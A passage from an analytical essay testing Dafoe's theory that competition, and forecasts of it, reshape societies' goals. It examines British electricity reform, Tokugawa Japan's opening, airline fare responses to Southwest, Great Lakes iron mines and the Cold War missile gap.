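Critics call evolutionary explanations that could fit any outcome "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, such as the leopard's spots. Elster complained that Marxists told such stories by changing the time scale. When a government acted against capitalists' immediate interests, Marxists said it was protecting their long-term ones.

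Dafoe guards against this in two ways. He limits the theory to places that meet its three conditions, and mainly to long periods and large scales, so a state that faced little competition can't count as a success for it. He also looks for societies that went against what competition favoured, such as Japan before 1853, and asks what ended their refusal. The theory could fail this test, since a refusal might survive the arrival of a much stronger rival. He doesn't rely on broad trends such as Moore's law, which he told 80,000 Hours were not sufficient evidence.

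These safeguards help, but researchers can still fit a story to the evidence. Dafoe knew how the Japanese case ended when he chose it. A prediction that a refusal will eventually end is hard to refute unless it gives a date. Researchers can reduce these problems by writing down, before they open the archives, how soon a goal should change after competition changes and what result would count against their explanation.

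Even a well-tested explanation of this kind may add little to what historians already know. Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, argues that even if every social practice of interest were an adaptation, social scientists would gain little by looking for adaptations. Biologists who study animal behaviour can concentrate on a few pressures, such as finding food and avoiding predators, but far more pressures act on social practices. Good evidence is also harder to get, because many of the relevant experiments are impossible. Where good evidence exists, people mostly knew what it shows already, because they have lived with these practices and recorded how they developed.

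Dafoe partly avoids the first difficulty by concentrating on military and economic competition. The lack of experiments remains a serious problem, though comparisons like the one between Kelda's northern and southern routes are a partial substitute. Bagg's point about repetition applies most strongly to conscious forecasts. A naval historian can write that the Admiralty built *Warrior* because it feared France, and calling this vicarious selection doesn't improve the explanation. The idea is more useful where nobody mentions a threat, as in the monastery forty years after it began to brew. The monks would say they take pride in their beer, and a historian without a theory of selection might not think to look at the budgets and elections that made brewing so important to them.

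## Two historical tests: British electricity and Japan's opening

Dafoe illustrates his theory with two countries that kept uncompetitive practices for a long time. Britain made its electricity in hundreds of small local power stations. Japan, under the Tokugawa shoguns, kept most foreigners out and, by Dafoe's account, gave up guns. Both later changed course. They may have done so because they forecast a loss, were already suffering one, or faced a threat from someone stronger. Competition could lie behind all three, but only a change based on a forecast counts as vicarious selection.

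### London's seventy power stations

The British case comes from *Networks of power* (1983), in which the American historian of technology Thomas Hughes (1923–2014) compared electricity supply in London, Berlin and Chicago. He titled the London chapter "The Primacy of Politics" and the Chicago one "The Dominance of Technology". Chicago had a few large power stations and London a great many small ones, although engineers in both cities could buy much the same machinery. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (Understanding Society, 2020), Hughes attributed the difference to political boundaries, local independence and culture. In a 1987 essay he called such differences "technological styles".

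Hughes, in *Managing Change* (1977), took his London figures from a government report of 1918. Some 70 local authorities in London supplied the public from about 70 stations, using 50 types of current, 10 frequencies and 24 voltages. Seven railway and tramway systems could not exchange power because their equipment did not match. Nationally, 230 companies and 327 local authorities sold electricity in 1916.

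Small separate stations were expensive because nobody could store much electricity. Each station needed enough machinery for its busiest hour, and a spare machine in case one broke down. Suppose five towns each need 10 megawatts at their busiest and each keeps a spare 10-megawatt machine. Together they own 100 megawatts of plant. If they connected their networks, they might need only two spare machines between them, for a total of 70 megawatts. They would need even less if some towns were busiest in the morning and others in the evening.

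British law favoured small systems. Parliament had given local authorities the right to buy out a private electricity company in their area after a fixed number of years, and a system that crossed several boundaries was hard for any one council to regulate or buy. In 1905 Charles Merz, a consulting engineer from Newcastle, was the chief witness for a bill to give London a single system, but local interests in Parliament defeated it. David Lloyd George, the future prime minister, told Merz that electricity supply was a matter of politics, not engineering.

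Dafoe attributes the small systems to British ideas about democracy. That is partly right, but some councils had also put money into gasworks or small power stations and did not want a large competitor. The record doesn't show how much of the resistance came from principle rather than the wish to protect an investment.

Governments elsewhere made it easier to build large systems. From about 1906 American states began to give electricity companies a monopoly over a wide area in return for control over their prices, and Bavaria did something similar in 1913. In Chicago Samuel Insull, who ran the main company, kept cutting prices to sell more. *American Genesis*, a later book by Hughes, describes the charts Insull liked to show, on which London had high prices and low output while Chicago had low prices and high output. Londoners were therefore already paying more for electricity because of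 local control before 1914.

In the north-east of England, by contrast, Merz and his associates had by 1916 built a connected system that covered 1,400 square miles and served an industrial region that made about half of Britain's ships and a third of its iron. Hughes ranks it among the most economical in the world. They built most of the system in peacetime, so large systems could develop without a war if a company could cover a wide area and sell to heavy industry.

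### What the war changed

Before the war, most factories generated their own power. Munitions factories needed a great deal of it, and by November 1918 almost 95 per cent of them took it from central stations, according to *Security of Supply* (Coleman, 2019), a doctoral thesis on the state's role in British electricity. The country's generating capacity nearly doubled. In Barrow-in-Furness, a shipbuilding town, electricity output had risen by 283 per cent by the middle of 1916.

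By October 1915 the shortages were already so severe that Birmingham's officials cut off the current to the city's trams to keep the factories running. Coal prices more than doubled during the war, according to Works in Progress' *How the world's first electric grid was built*. Linking power stations saved coal because the efficient ones could generate more of the electricity. In May 1916 the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for industry, urged neighbouring suppliers to connect their systems. Engineers in Lancashire and Cheshire calculated that this would save them about £82,000.

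Yet the suppliers made few connections, mainly because their equipment was incompatible. William McLellan, Merz's business partner, ran the Ministry of Munitions' electricity department. He complained that he had often had to enlarge inefficient, badly located stations because of the urgency of war. The war therefore expanded the old system but did little to reorganise it.

Some of the change lasted. Coleman thinks it unlikely that any factory that had switched to central power went back to generating its own. The government's control over who could have new equipment or a new connection ended with the emergency, but engineers came out of the war with detailed plans for a national system and seats on the committees that would consider them.

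The United States had a similar experience but a different result. *Innovation, Interconnection, and Institutions*, a paper on American power systems, describes how military engineers helped companies link their networks during the war. Some links followed in the 1920s and 1930s, but state regulation and the financial excesses of the companies that owned the utilities held back large-scale integration. Laws passed in peacetime explain much of why the war led to a national grid in Britain but not in the United States.

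### From the 1919 Act to the national grid

In 1917 Merz wrote most of a report on electricity for the Ministry of Reconstruction, which was planning for after the war. He argued that the leading industrial countries used the most advanced energy technology, that this now meant large regional systems, and that Britain had to adopt them if it wanted to lead. He pointed out that American workers had more electric power available than British ones.

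This looks like vicarious selection, since Merz used a forecast about rivals to argue for change, but fear of foreign industry doesn't explain why he wanted large systems. He had already wanted a single system for London in 1905, long before he made this argument. The fear may explain why other people came to agree with him, since Hughes suggests that appeals to the national interest probably carried more weight in Parliament than technical ones.

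They did not agree quickly. The government's 1919 bill would have given new district boards compulsory powers to take over power stations. The House of Lords objected, and ministers dropped those powers to get the rest of the bill through. The Electricity (Supply) Act, passed in December 1919, thirteen months after the armistice, therefore did not make the wartime lesson binding. It created Electricity Commissioners who could propose mergers but not impose them. The government tried to restore the compulsory powers in 1920 and failed. Very few suppliers formed joint authorities, according to Western Power Distribution's *World war one and the electricity network*, which counts only two in the large part of Britain that the company later served.

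In 1925 a committee under Lord Weir, an industrialist, returned to the question with Merz among its technical advisers. It printed a table showing that Britain used less electricity per person than Tasmania or Shanghai. The comparison was less alarming than it looked, because several of the places ahead of Britain had hydroelectric power. The committee proposed reducing the number of generating stations from more than 400 to fewer than 60 and linking them with high-voltage lines. Merz's firm predicted that the cost of generating electricity would fall by 42 per cent between 1925 and 1932.

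A cabinet committee accepted the engineering but warned ministers not to exaggerate the benefits, because power was a very small part of the cost of manufacturing. If electricity makes up 4 per cent of a factory's costs, a 42 per cent cut in its price lowers the total by less than 2 per cent, which would help an exporter but rarely decide whether the firm survives.

The Electricity (Supply) Act of December 1926 gave the state the power it had lacked in 1919. It created the Central Electricity Board, which built the grid, chose which stations would supply it, told them how much to generate, and sold the power to local suppliers. In a compromise with local government, the Act let councils and companies keep their stations and local wires.

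Coleman doubts that the bill would have passed without the General Strike of May 1926, which showed how much the country depended on electricity. The cabinet committee had endorsed the technical plan ten months earlier, so the strike did not give ministers the idea, though it may have helped the bill pass.

The Board had most of the grid working by the mid-1930s, and from 1938 it ran the regional networks as one national system. Dafoe's two accounts differ on the date of the change. His 2015 article puts the turning point in the First World War, but in his interview with 80,000 Hours he said that the local systems lasted until the Second, when they became too expensive and Britain chose a national grid. The earlier date is closer, but the First World War produced a plan and a weak law, and the grid followed from a stronger law that Parliament passed in 1926. The later date fits only the end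 of local ownership, since councils and companies kept their electricity businesses until the government nationalised them in 1948.

### Cost, fear and law

Saving money was not the whole explanation, or the north-east would have been the last place to disturb. The Board chose a standard frequency of 50 cycles a second, which most of the country and most of Europe already used, but Merz's system in the north-east ran at 40. A transformer can join networks with different voltages but can't change the frequency, so joining the grid meant converting or replacing generators and motors across the region.

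In 1926 officials expected conversion to cost about £10.5 million nationwide, but by 1930 the estimate for the north-east alone was £9 million. Suppliers and large customers there objected that they already had cheap power and would gain little. A member of Merz's own firm advised the Board not to convert the region. The work went ahead only after the government agreed to pay part of the cost from unemployment relief funds. The decision reflected the value of a national standard, export orders for British manufacturers and jobs in a depression, as well as the price of electricity.

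Coleman argues, with some good evidence, that historians have paid too much attention to efficiency and too little to security. In 1925 the Air Ministry supported the grid because, if bombers destroyed one station, others could supply its customers. Sir John Snell, the engineer who presented the plan to ministers, listed security first among his reasons for linking stations. These officials were preparing for an attack that nobody had yet made, which is a clear case of vicarious selection. The Second World War later tested their forecast, and the grid adapted well to wartime demands, although the stations sometimes ran short of coal.

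It is less clear that this forecast decided the matter. The Air Ministry also asked for fewer large stations in the south, above all around London, but one of the first big stations built after the Act was at Battersea, less than two miles from Parliament. In his summary, Coleman calls security the overriding factor in both peace and war, but elsewhere in the thesis he writes that economy mattered most in peacetime.

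The most likely explanation combines an existing loss with a change in the law. British customers had been paying too much for electricity since before 1914. Engineers had known how to lower the cost for almost as long, but local authorities had been able to stop them. Wartime shortages made the problem obvious to more people. Forecasts of German and American competition helped win votes, and forecasts of bombing helped win over the armed forces. The local suppliers changed mostly because the 1926 Act left them little choice.

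This supports Dafoe's view that a country can keep to a political preference for decades despite its disadvantages and then find them too great. It gives much less support to the claim that military competition forced the change, because the north-east, Chicago and Berlin had all built large systems before the war. It also provides little evidence about changes in ultimate goals. The government gave up some local control to change how Britain made electricity, but there is no sign that it came to value local government less in other matters.

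### Guns under the Tokugawa

Dafoe treats Japan as his best case because the Japanese seem to have refused a technology that plainly helped win wars. Firearms reached Japan in 1543 with Portuguese traders whose ship had sheltered from a storm at Tanegashima. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry, the island's young lord bought two muskets and told a swordsmith to copy them. Gunsmiths soon made them in large numbers, and armies used them throughout the civil wars of the later sixteenth century. The Tokugawa family won those wars and ruled as shoguns from 1603 to 1868. After a last campaign at Osaka in 1614–15, there was very little fighting for more than two centuries.

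*Giving Up the Gun* (Perrin 1995, first published in 1979) gives the best-known version of the claim that Japan then gave up firearms and returned to the sword. Dafoe told much the same story in the interview. He said the shogunate gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how, so that Japan in a sense "uninvented" the firearm.

Later historians have found guns in too many places for this to be true. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, shows that they were surprisingly common in villages, particularly around Edo, the shogun's capital and now Tokyo. Farmers used them to frighten or kill the animals that ate their crops, and for most of the period people thought of them as farm tools. In the early nineteenth century a Dutchman from the trading post at Nagasaki described a marching party carrying many matchlocks with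 their fuses lit. MLIT notes that gunsmiths kept supplying the shogunate, although it restricted who could make and own weapons. Enomoto (2018), in *Overcoming Myths about Japanese Sword-Hunting and Firearms Control*, treats as a myth the related belief that Japan's strict modern gun laws go back to these early controls.

Japan did fall behind in a different way, because its gunsmiths were still making matchlocks, fired with a burning cord, long after European armies had moved on to flintlocks and then to percussion caps. Europeans had also learned to fire explosive shells from heavy naval guns. Japanese lords had few wars in which better guns would have helped them, and the shogun had good reason not to want his vassals to have them. As Rob Wiblin remarked to Dafoe, the sea also protected Japan from invasion, while a kingdom on the Asian steppe had no comparable protection.

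This weakens Dafoe's example more than his theory. Military-economic adaptationism predicts that weapons will improve slowly where armies seldom fight, as they did in Japan. But a country that keeps its guns and has little reason to improve them is not clearly refusing to adapt to competition. Japan's strict limits on foreign trade and travel are better evidence of a refusal, because the shogunate enforced them for two centuries even though they did some harm to its own merchants.

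Howell also finds that people began to see guns as weapons again in the 1840s, before the American steamships arrived in 1853. They did so because they feared disorder at home, including from masterless samurai and people who had left their registered villages. A historian who looked only for foreign threats would miss this change.

### The news from China

Japan's rulers had a warning about Western navies more than ten years before one forced them to negotiate. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and Dutch and Chinese merchants brought the news to Nagasaki. Since 1825 the shogunate had ordered coastal defenders to fire on foreign ships on sight. In 1842 it withdrew the order and told the defenders to give such ships fuel and water and send them away. Officials had seen a larger neighbour lose a war and changed their rules to avoid a similar one, although no foreign power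 had defeated Japan or demanded the change.

Some lords went further. The domain of Saga had to help defend Nagasaki, where a British warship had entered the harbour in 1808 and left unharmed. By 1852 Saga was casting iron cannon in a furnace its men had built with the help of a Dutch book. This is also anticipation, although the 1808 humiliation helped prompt it.

The same forecast had little effect on the main policy. In 1844 the king of the Netherlands wrote to the shogun, citing China's defeat and advising him to open the country before someone forced him to. The shogunate politely declined, although it now had the right information and most of the argument for opening, nine years before it gave way. One likely reason is that the shogun's family had upheld the restrictions for two centuries, and he would have looked weak if he had dropped them without visible need.

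### A threat and a forecast

Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived off Edo in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers. He carried a letter from the American president asking for trade, supplies of coal and good treatment for shipwrecked sailors, and said he would return for an answer. Dafoe repeats an account, which some historians doubt, that Perry also sent white flags for the Japanese to use if they wanted to surrender. Edo had about a million people and depended on food brought by sea, so Perry had little need to land troops. The shogunate asked the lords for advice. Many wanted to refuse, but few thought the coastal defences could stop him. Perry came back early in 1854 with a larger squadron, and in March the shogunate agreed to open two ports to American ships.

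That decision also rested on a forecast, since Perry had not shelled anything. On Dafoe's broad definition, giving in to a threat could therefore count as vicarious selection. There is good reason to keep the two apart, though, because someone who makes a threat chooses the penalty, announces it, and offers to withhold it in return for something he wants. The target only has to judge whether he means it. When people foresee a decline, nobody is offering to stop it in return for a concession, so they have to work out for themselves what would help.

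A response to a threat should match the demand and weaken if the threat goes away, while a response to a forecast may go well beyond what anyone has demanded. Perry demanded ports and supplies, and Japan granted them in the treaty under coercion. He did not demand that Japan build a navy, but the shogunate expected more such visitors. Within months of his first visit it ended its old ban on building large ships, and in 1855 it opened a naval school at Nagasaki with Dutch instructors.

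The distinction also matters because a threat can make its target less competitive. Under treaties of 1858 and an agreement of 1866, Western powers held most of Japan's import duties to about 5 per cent. This weakened Japan by leaving it little room to protect new industries. Japan accepted the policy because it was already weak, not as an adaptation to economic competition.

The trade treaty of 1858 came from a mixture of pressures. Townsend Harris, the American consul, had no fleet of his own to impose it. He argued that the British and French, who were then fighting China, would soon arrive with harsher demands, and that Japan would do better to sign with him first. The officials who agreed were acting on a forecast from a man who had an interest in the treaty.

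### Defeat and the Meiji reforms

After 1858 the Japanese were also learning from losses they had already suffered. Foreign traders could exchange silver for Japanese gold at about five to one by weight and sell the gold abroad at about fifteen to one, tripling their money. Gold flowed out of the country until the shogunate changed its coinage, and prices rose sharply. In 1860, samurai who blamed the government for admitting foreigners murdered its chief minister.

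Two powerful domains in south-western Japan, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought the foreigners. In 1863 a British squadron shelled Kagoshima, Satsuma's capital, in a dispute over the killing of a British merchant. Chōshū fired on foreign ships in the strait of Shimonoseki, and in 1864 a fleet from four Western countries destroyed its batteries. Both domains then largely gave up trying to expel foreigners by force and began to buy Western weapons. They learned by being defeated, a slow and damaging process that vicarious selection is supposed to replace.

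Civil conflict soon gave the domains another reason to arm. The shogunate was preparing to punish Chōshū, which in 1865 bought about 7,000 modern rifles with Satsuma's help. The next year its troops repelled a much larger shogunal force. In 1868 the two domains and their allies overthrew the shogunate and proclaimed a restored imperial government under the young emperor Meiji. Foreign powers had created the crisis, but the rifles were meant for use against other Japanese in a struggle over who would govern. Domestic competition therefore did as much as foreign competition to spread new weapons in this period.

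The new government's main reforms went far beyond what any foreigner had demanded. In 1871 it abolished the domains. It sent many of its leaders on a tour of America and Europe that lasted almost two years. It introduced compulsory schooling in 1872 and conscription in 1873, and in 1876 it ended the stipends on which samurai families had lived, although most of its leaders were samurai themselves. The leaders feared that a divided and poor country would lose its independence, and their slogan was "rich country, strong army".

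These reforms are the best evidence for Dafoe from the two cases, because the rulers changed how the society worked, including the privileges of their own class, partly to avoid a defeat that had not happened. They had other motives too. Conscripts helped to put down a samurai rebellion in 1877, and stipends had taken up a large part of the budget. The government also wanted to end the treaties that exempted foreigners from Japanese courts, and Western governments would not agree until Japan had laws that they recognised as civilised. It therefore adopted some of the new legal codes to gain Western acceptance, though that acceptance would also bring a practical benefit.

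The power of steamships and cannon clearly forced Japan to sign the treaty of 1854. Its link to the reforms of the 1870s is less direct than Dafoe suggested when he told 80,000 Hours that the Japanese case is unusually clean because this power so clearly forced the change. Different rulers made those reforms about twenty years after the treaty, following a currency crisis, two bombardments and a civil war, and they had studied the West and drawn their own conclusions. Japan therefore supports the narrower claim that a much stronger rival can end a country's isolation, and that leaders who see their own weakness may then rebuild the state in ways nobody has demanded. It doesn't show that those leaders had to succeed, or that others would have made the same choices.

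### Why two cases are not enough

Even if both histories fitted Dafoe's theory perfectly, they would be weak evidence of how often it holds. A rule that held in only half of all countries would still fit two randomly chosen countries a quarter of the time. Dafoe also didn't choose these cases at random. Both are refusals that ended, so they can't show how often refusals last.

The United States, by contrast, has never had a single national grid, though it has been the world's largest economy for more than a century. Most of Texas still has its own grid, largely because its electricity companies wanted to stay outside federal regulation. A political preference about who controls electricity has survived in a country that competes very well. Dafoe could answer that a grid the size of Texas is large enough to capture most of the savings. That may be true, but then competition left room for a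 political choice.

Japan's neighbours faced similar threats but responded differently. Siam, now Thailand, signed an unequal trade treaty with Britain in 1855, reformed its government more gradually than Japan, and kept its independence. China lost wars in 1842 and 1860, well before Japan's main reforms, but its central government changed more slowly, and China lost to Japan in 1895. Japan used gunboats to force a treaty on Korea in 1876 and annexed the country in 1910. Strong outside pressure helps explain why none of the four states could carry on as before, but their different responses also depended on other causes, such as who held power, what they believed, and whether they could afford to act on it.

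A better test would start with a list of cases chosen without regard to outcome, such as every country whose electricity supply was mainly local in 1914, or every Asian state that restricted Western trade in 1840. For each case, researchers would record when its leaders first forecast a danger, when they first suffered a loss, when anyone threatened them, and what they changed after each. This would take far more work than two case studies, but it would also count the leaders who saw the danger and did little or nothing, as the shogunate did after the Dutch king's letter.

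## How organisations respond to rivals who have not yet arrived

In Britain and Japan, forecasts, threats and losses came so close together that historians can't fully separate their effects. Economists have had more success with markets in which some time passes between a rival's approach and its arrival. A firm that changes its behaviour during that time is acting on a forecast, because it has not yet lost customers to that rival.

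### Airlines before Southwest arrived

In October 2006 Southwest Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, began flying from Washington Dulles. It already flew from Cleveland, so the airlines flying between Cleveland and Dulles could guess that Southwest might start flying that route too. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, studied how established airlines respond to this kind of threat.

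The study used a 10 per cent sample of American domestic tickets from 1993 to 2004. On 704 routes, Southwest served the airports at both ends before it flew between them. It then had an 18.5 per cent chance of starting the route in any given quarter, about 70 times the chance on other routes. At that rate it would enter more than half of these routes within a year.

Goolsbee and Syverson compared the fares of seven large airlines on these routes with their fares two to three years before Southwest reached the second airport. Fares were 17 per cent lower by the quarter Southwest arrived there, and eventually 29 per cent lower after it began flying the route. More than half of the fall therefore came before Southwest entered. Southwest could sometimes already sell connecting journeys between the two airports, but the results were similar when Goolsbee and Syverson counted these as entry.

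A drop in the cost of using an airport would not explain all of the fall in fares. Fares on the threatened routes were still 15 per cent lower after allowing for what the same airlines charged from the same airports to places that Southwest did not serve. Fares from neighbouring airports showed no clear change. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago's Midway airport, for example, fares from O'Hare, across the city, did not fall.

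The study's main weakness is that fares began to fall about nine months before Southwest reached the second airport. This may also have been anticipation, since Southwest usually announced a new airport about six months ahead and had to negotiate for gates before that. But Lawford (2025), in *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, notes that Southwest may have chosen routes where fares were already falling for other reasons. Given the rest of the evidence, he thinks anticipation is more likely.

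The airlines may have cut fares to keep Southwest away, or to win their customers' loyalty before it came. Goolsbee and Syverson looked at 223 routes that Southwest began flying as soon as it started operating at the second airport. Southwest had announced these routes in advance, so the other airlines had little hope of stopping it, and they made no significant cuts before it arrived. That suggests they cut fares elsewhere to deter Southwest, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference between these routes and the others.

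Gedge, Roberts and Sweeting (2014) developed the deterrence explanation into a model. In the model, an airline that is alone on a route keeps its fares low to convince a potential rival that the airline's costs are low and that entering would be unprofitable. On either explanation, the airline gives up some profit now to protect its profit later.

### Later airline studies

Lawford repeated the test with data from 1999 to 2022 and found a much weaker effect on fares. His stricter rules left 78 threatened routes. In the two quarters after Southwest began serving both airports, fares were 6 to 8 per cent lower than two to three years before. But this drop was not statistically significant when he allowed for correlation between an airline's fares on the same route from quarter to quarter. Fares fell by 16 to 18 per cent after Southwest entered, and that result held in every version of the test.

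The number of seats changed much more than fares did. The established airlines offered about 30 per cent more seats when Southwest began serving both airports, and 43 per cent more when it began flying between them. Goolsbee and Syverson had found no clear increase in seats. Lawford concludes that airlines used to respond by cutting fares and now respond mainly by adding seats.

That may be right, but the increase began six quarters before Southwest served both airports. Southwest may have chosen growing routes, where other airlines would have added seats anyway. Nearly 60 per cent of the routes came from its arrival at two airports, Denver in 2006 and Atlanta in 2012, so local events could explain much of the increase. Lawford also included only routes that Southwest eventually entered, which leaves out any that the established airlines successfully defended.

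Some researchers have found no fare cuts before entry. According to Lawford's summary, Ethiraj and Zhou (2019) found none between 2003 and 2012, although fares fell by 11 to 18 per cent after entry. Traditional airlines, unlike low-cost ones, added seats in advance. Tan (2016) found that fares rose by up to 2.5 per cent in some of the quarters before Southwest entered, but did not look separately at routes under threat.

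Airlines also don't treat every possible entrant as a threat. Gayle and Wu (2013), in *A Re-examination of Incumbents' Response to the Threat of Entry*, found that incumbents cut fares by more when the possible entrant had a hub at one end of the route, and raised them when it was an alliance partner. According to Lawford, their figures show that fares were about 1 per cent lower with one more airline serving both ends of a route but not flying it, and 4.5 per cent lower with one more airline flying it. These figures compare routes within 2007, so they don't show any airline changing its fares over time.

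An airline can also prepare in ways that fares don't show. Lawford cites evidence that airlines threatened by Southwest agreed more often to sell seats on each other's flights, and held more of their debt in long-term loans. Researchers who examine partnerships and debt as well as fares and seats can detect these responses, but they also have four opportunities to mistake a coincidence for a response.

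The evidence for early fare cuts is strongest in the oldest data. Lawford suggests that the established airlines may since have become strong enough to wait until a rival enters before cutting fares. Part of the difference could also come from Southwest's records, because until 1998 it reported each leg of a journey separately, which makes its return tickets hard to identify.

### Iron ore mines under threat

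For nearly a century, the mines around the Great Lakes had no foreign competition in supplying the region's steelworks, because shipping ore from abroad cost too much. In the late 1970s, Brazilian ore delivered to Chicago would have cost over 20 per cent more than local ore. Then steelmaking slumped on both sides of the Atlantic, the price of ore in Europe collapsed, and by the early 1980s Brazilian producers were offering to deliver ore to Chicago for over 20 per cent less than the local price.

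In *What Determines Productivity?*, Schmitz (2005) studied how the American and Canadian mines responded. Their output per hour of work hardly changed during the 1970s, then doubled within a few years. Schmitz split the gain at Minnesota's eight mines producing pellets, a processed form of ore, much as the formula for market share splits a change in average goals. Closing the less productive mines never accounted for more than 7 per cent of the gain. Changes within the surviving mines accounted for at least 73 per cent in almost every comparison, and usually for much more.

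The changes were mainly to the rules about who could do which job. Before the crisis, a machine's operator could not tighten its bolts or replace a fuse, and had to wait for a repair worker while the machine stood idle. There were close to 30 kinds of repair worker, each with their own tasks, so a welder might wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could have done. When a shift ended, a mining truck sat idle while a van fetched its driver and then brought out the next driver.

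The largest mine, Minntac, estimated that it needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators it allowed to maintain their own machines. Repair work there fell from over half of all hours to about 28 per cent. New technology contributed little, because the mines were buying hardly any equipment.

The Brazilian producers were already quoting prices to customers, so they were closer to arriving than Southwest was on most of the routes it threatened. Schmitz still describes them as potential competitors, and says the mines' improvements pushed them out of the region. The mines are a difficult example, though, because they had already lost business for another reason. Minnesota's pellet output fell by roughly half between 1980 and 1982 because the steelworks needed less ore. Owners mothballed a quarter of the state's mines and temporarily closed the rest. The miners who gave up their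 old rules had therefore seen unemployment as well as heard about Brazil.

Schmitz compares iron ore with the American steel industry, which also suffered badly and adopted more new technology. Yet steel's output per hour rose by 63 per cent between 1980 and 1988, compared with 103 per cent in iron ore. He suggests that steelworkers knew their industry would survive in some form, while miners did not. If so, the expectation of worse to come added to the effect of the losses on productivity. But the two industries differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much.

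The Robe River mine in Australia was in no danger when its new owners replaced the senior managers in July 1986 and abruptly abolished restrictive work rules. Output per hour tripled. No other Australian mine made similar changes for many years. Competition could therefore bring about such a change, but determined new leaders could do it without that pressure.

It is still unclear why the Great Lakes mines did not change sooner, when the old rules wasted so much money. Greenwood and Weiss (2013), in *Mining Surplus*, observe that companies and unions had been dividing large profits between them. Schmitz doubts that the workers simply wanted an easier day, because that would not have given them a reason to keep the machines idle too. He suggests that the groups could not agree on how to divide the savings, or did not trust each other to keep to an agreement. The prospect of closure would have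 made both problems less important.

### States that expect more competition

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, whose finding that states adopt technology faster when power is widely spread came up earlier, studied twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured how concentrated power was each year with this formula, where p is a state's share of the world's resources and n is the number of states:

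√[(Σ p² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Each state's share combines population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, energy use, and iron and steel production. The score is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. Four states with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the resources score about 0.26. If the largest state's share rises to 70 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, the score is 0.6.

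When the real score fell from 0.28 to 0.24, the average use of a new technology per person grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent. Over ten years, use would grow by about 72 per cent instead of 52 per cent. Fear of other states matters in the theory because established industries usually press governments to obstruct new technology.

This evidence is weaker than its 80,000-plus observations suggest, because every country has the same concentration score in a given year. There are only 188 separate scores, and consecutive ones are similar. Milner and Solstad also analysed yearly world averages and got the same result. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. That makes it less likely that new technology was redistributing power in the short run, but something else, such as a long period of growing trade, could still have affected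 both concentration and adoption.

The score also doesn't measure what any government expected, so the researchers turned to Sweden, where parliament had rejected state funding for railways for over a quarter of a century. Opponents said, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. In October 1853 the Crimean War began between Russia and the Ottoman Empire, and Britain and France later joined. Nobody had attacked Sweden, and its politicians worried mainly about the war's indirect effects. But parliament soon agreed to pay for railways, though their military uses had been known for years. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared them to fortifications.

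This is good evidence that a forecast of danger helped to change a policy, but it is one case, which Milner and Solstad chose to illustrate their theory. Railways would also cut the cost of moving goods by more than half. Any supporters who mainly wanted cheaper transport had good reason to talk about defence once a war had made people listen. Merz similarly appealed to fear of foreign industry when he wanted a larger electricity system.

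### The missile gap

The airlines were right to expect Southwest on most of the threatened routes. Governments often have less evidence, and their forecasts can stay wrong for years when a rival hides its weapons. After the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States.

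The numbers came from American intelligence agencies, which disagreed with each other. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records their forecasts from the year before. The last row of the table gives later American estimates for nearby dates.

| Source of the forecast | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
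| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Later estimates, counting launchers | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

If the later estimate is right, the Air Force's forecast for 1961 was at least eight times the true number, and the Army and Navy's was at least twice it. The size of the Soviet missile force mattered because American bombers were kept at a limited number of bases. An earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, a joint forecast by the intelligence agencies, described three possible Soviet programmes. The two larger ones would have given the Soviet Union enough missiles to threaten the whole system of bomber bases by the start of 1961.

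The agencies took almost two years to correct the forecasts after they began to argue about them. An internal history by the CIA (1975) dates the dispute with the Air Force to the estimates of late 1959, which the CIA had scheduled because the White House and Congress were worried. In April 1960 a group of analysts from the armed services, the CIA and the National Security Agency reported that they knew of only one operational launch site. In June 1961 the official estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), still put the number of launchers at 50 to 100. In September a memo that the State Department later published called this "probably too high". Later that month a new joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the number to between 10 and 25.

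Part of the delay was reasonable, because failing to find missiles proves little until one has searched most of the places they could be. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a hidden launch site exists. If photographs cover a fifth of the possible places and show nothing, that chance should fall only to 44 per cent. If they cover nine tenths and show nothing, it should fall to 9 per cent. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960 and the flights stopped. Satellites then covered far more of the country.

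Some of the people involved also stood to gain from a high forecast. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This is what one would expect if budgets influenced the estimates, but it doesn't show that anyone was dishonest. An interest in the answer doesn't make an estimate wrong either, since the Army and Navy had an interest in a low number and were closer to the truth. An earlier alarm about Soviet bombers had also proved exaggerated, and the military writer John Gresham reports that the generals who ran the American bomber force did not welcome this.

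John F. Kennedy gained too, by making the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to Military Wiki, an online encyclopedia, the director of the CIA briefed him that July on how far the estimates differed. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was no sign of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

The American build-up continued after the correction. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a number the Soviet force of 1961 could hardly have justified. But by then the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. Some of the Soviet build-up may have been a response to the American programme, in which case the mistaken forecast helped create the competition it had predicted.

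### The fear of a German atomic bomb

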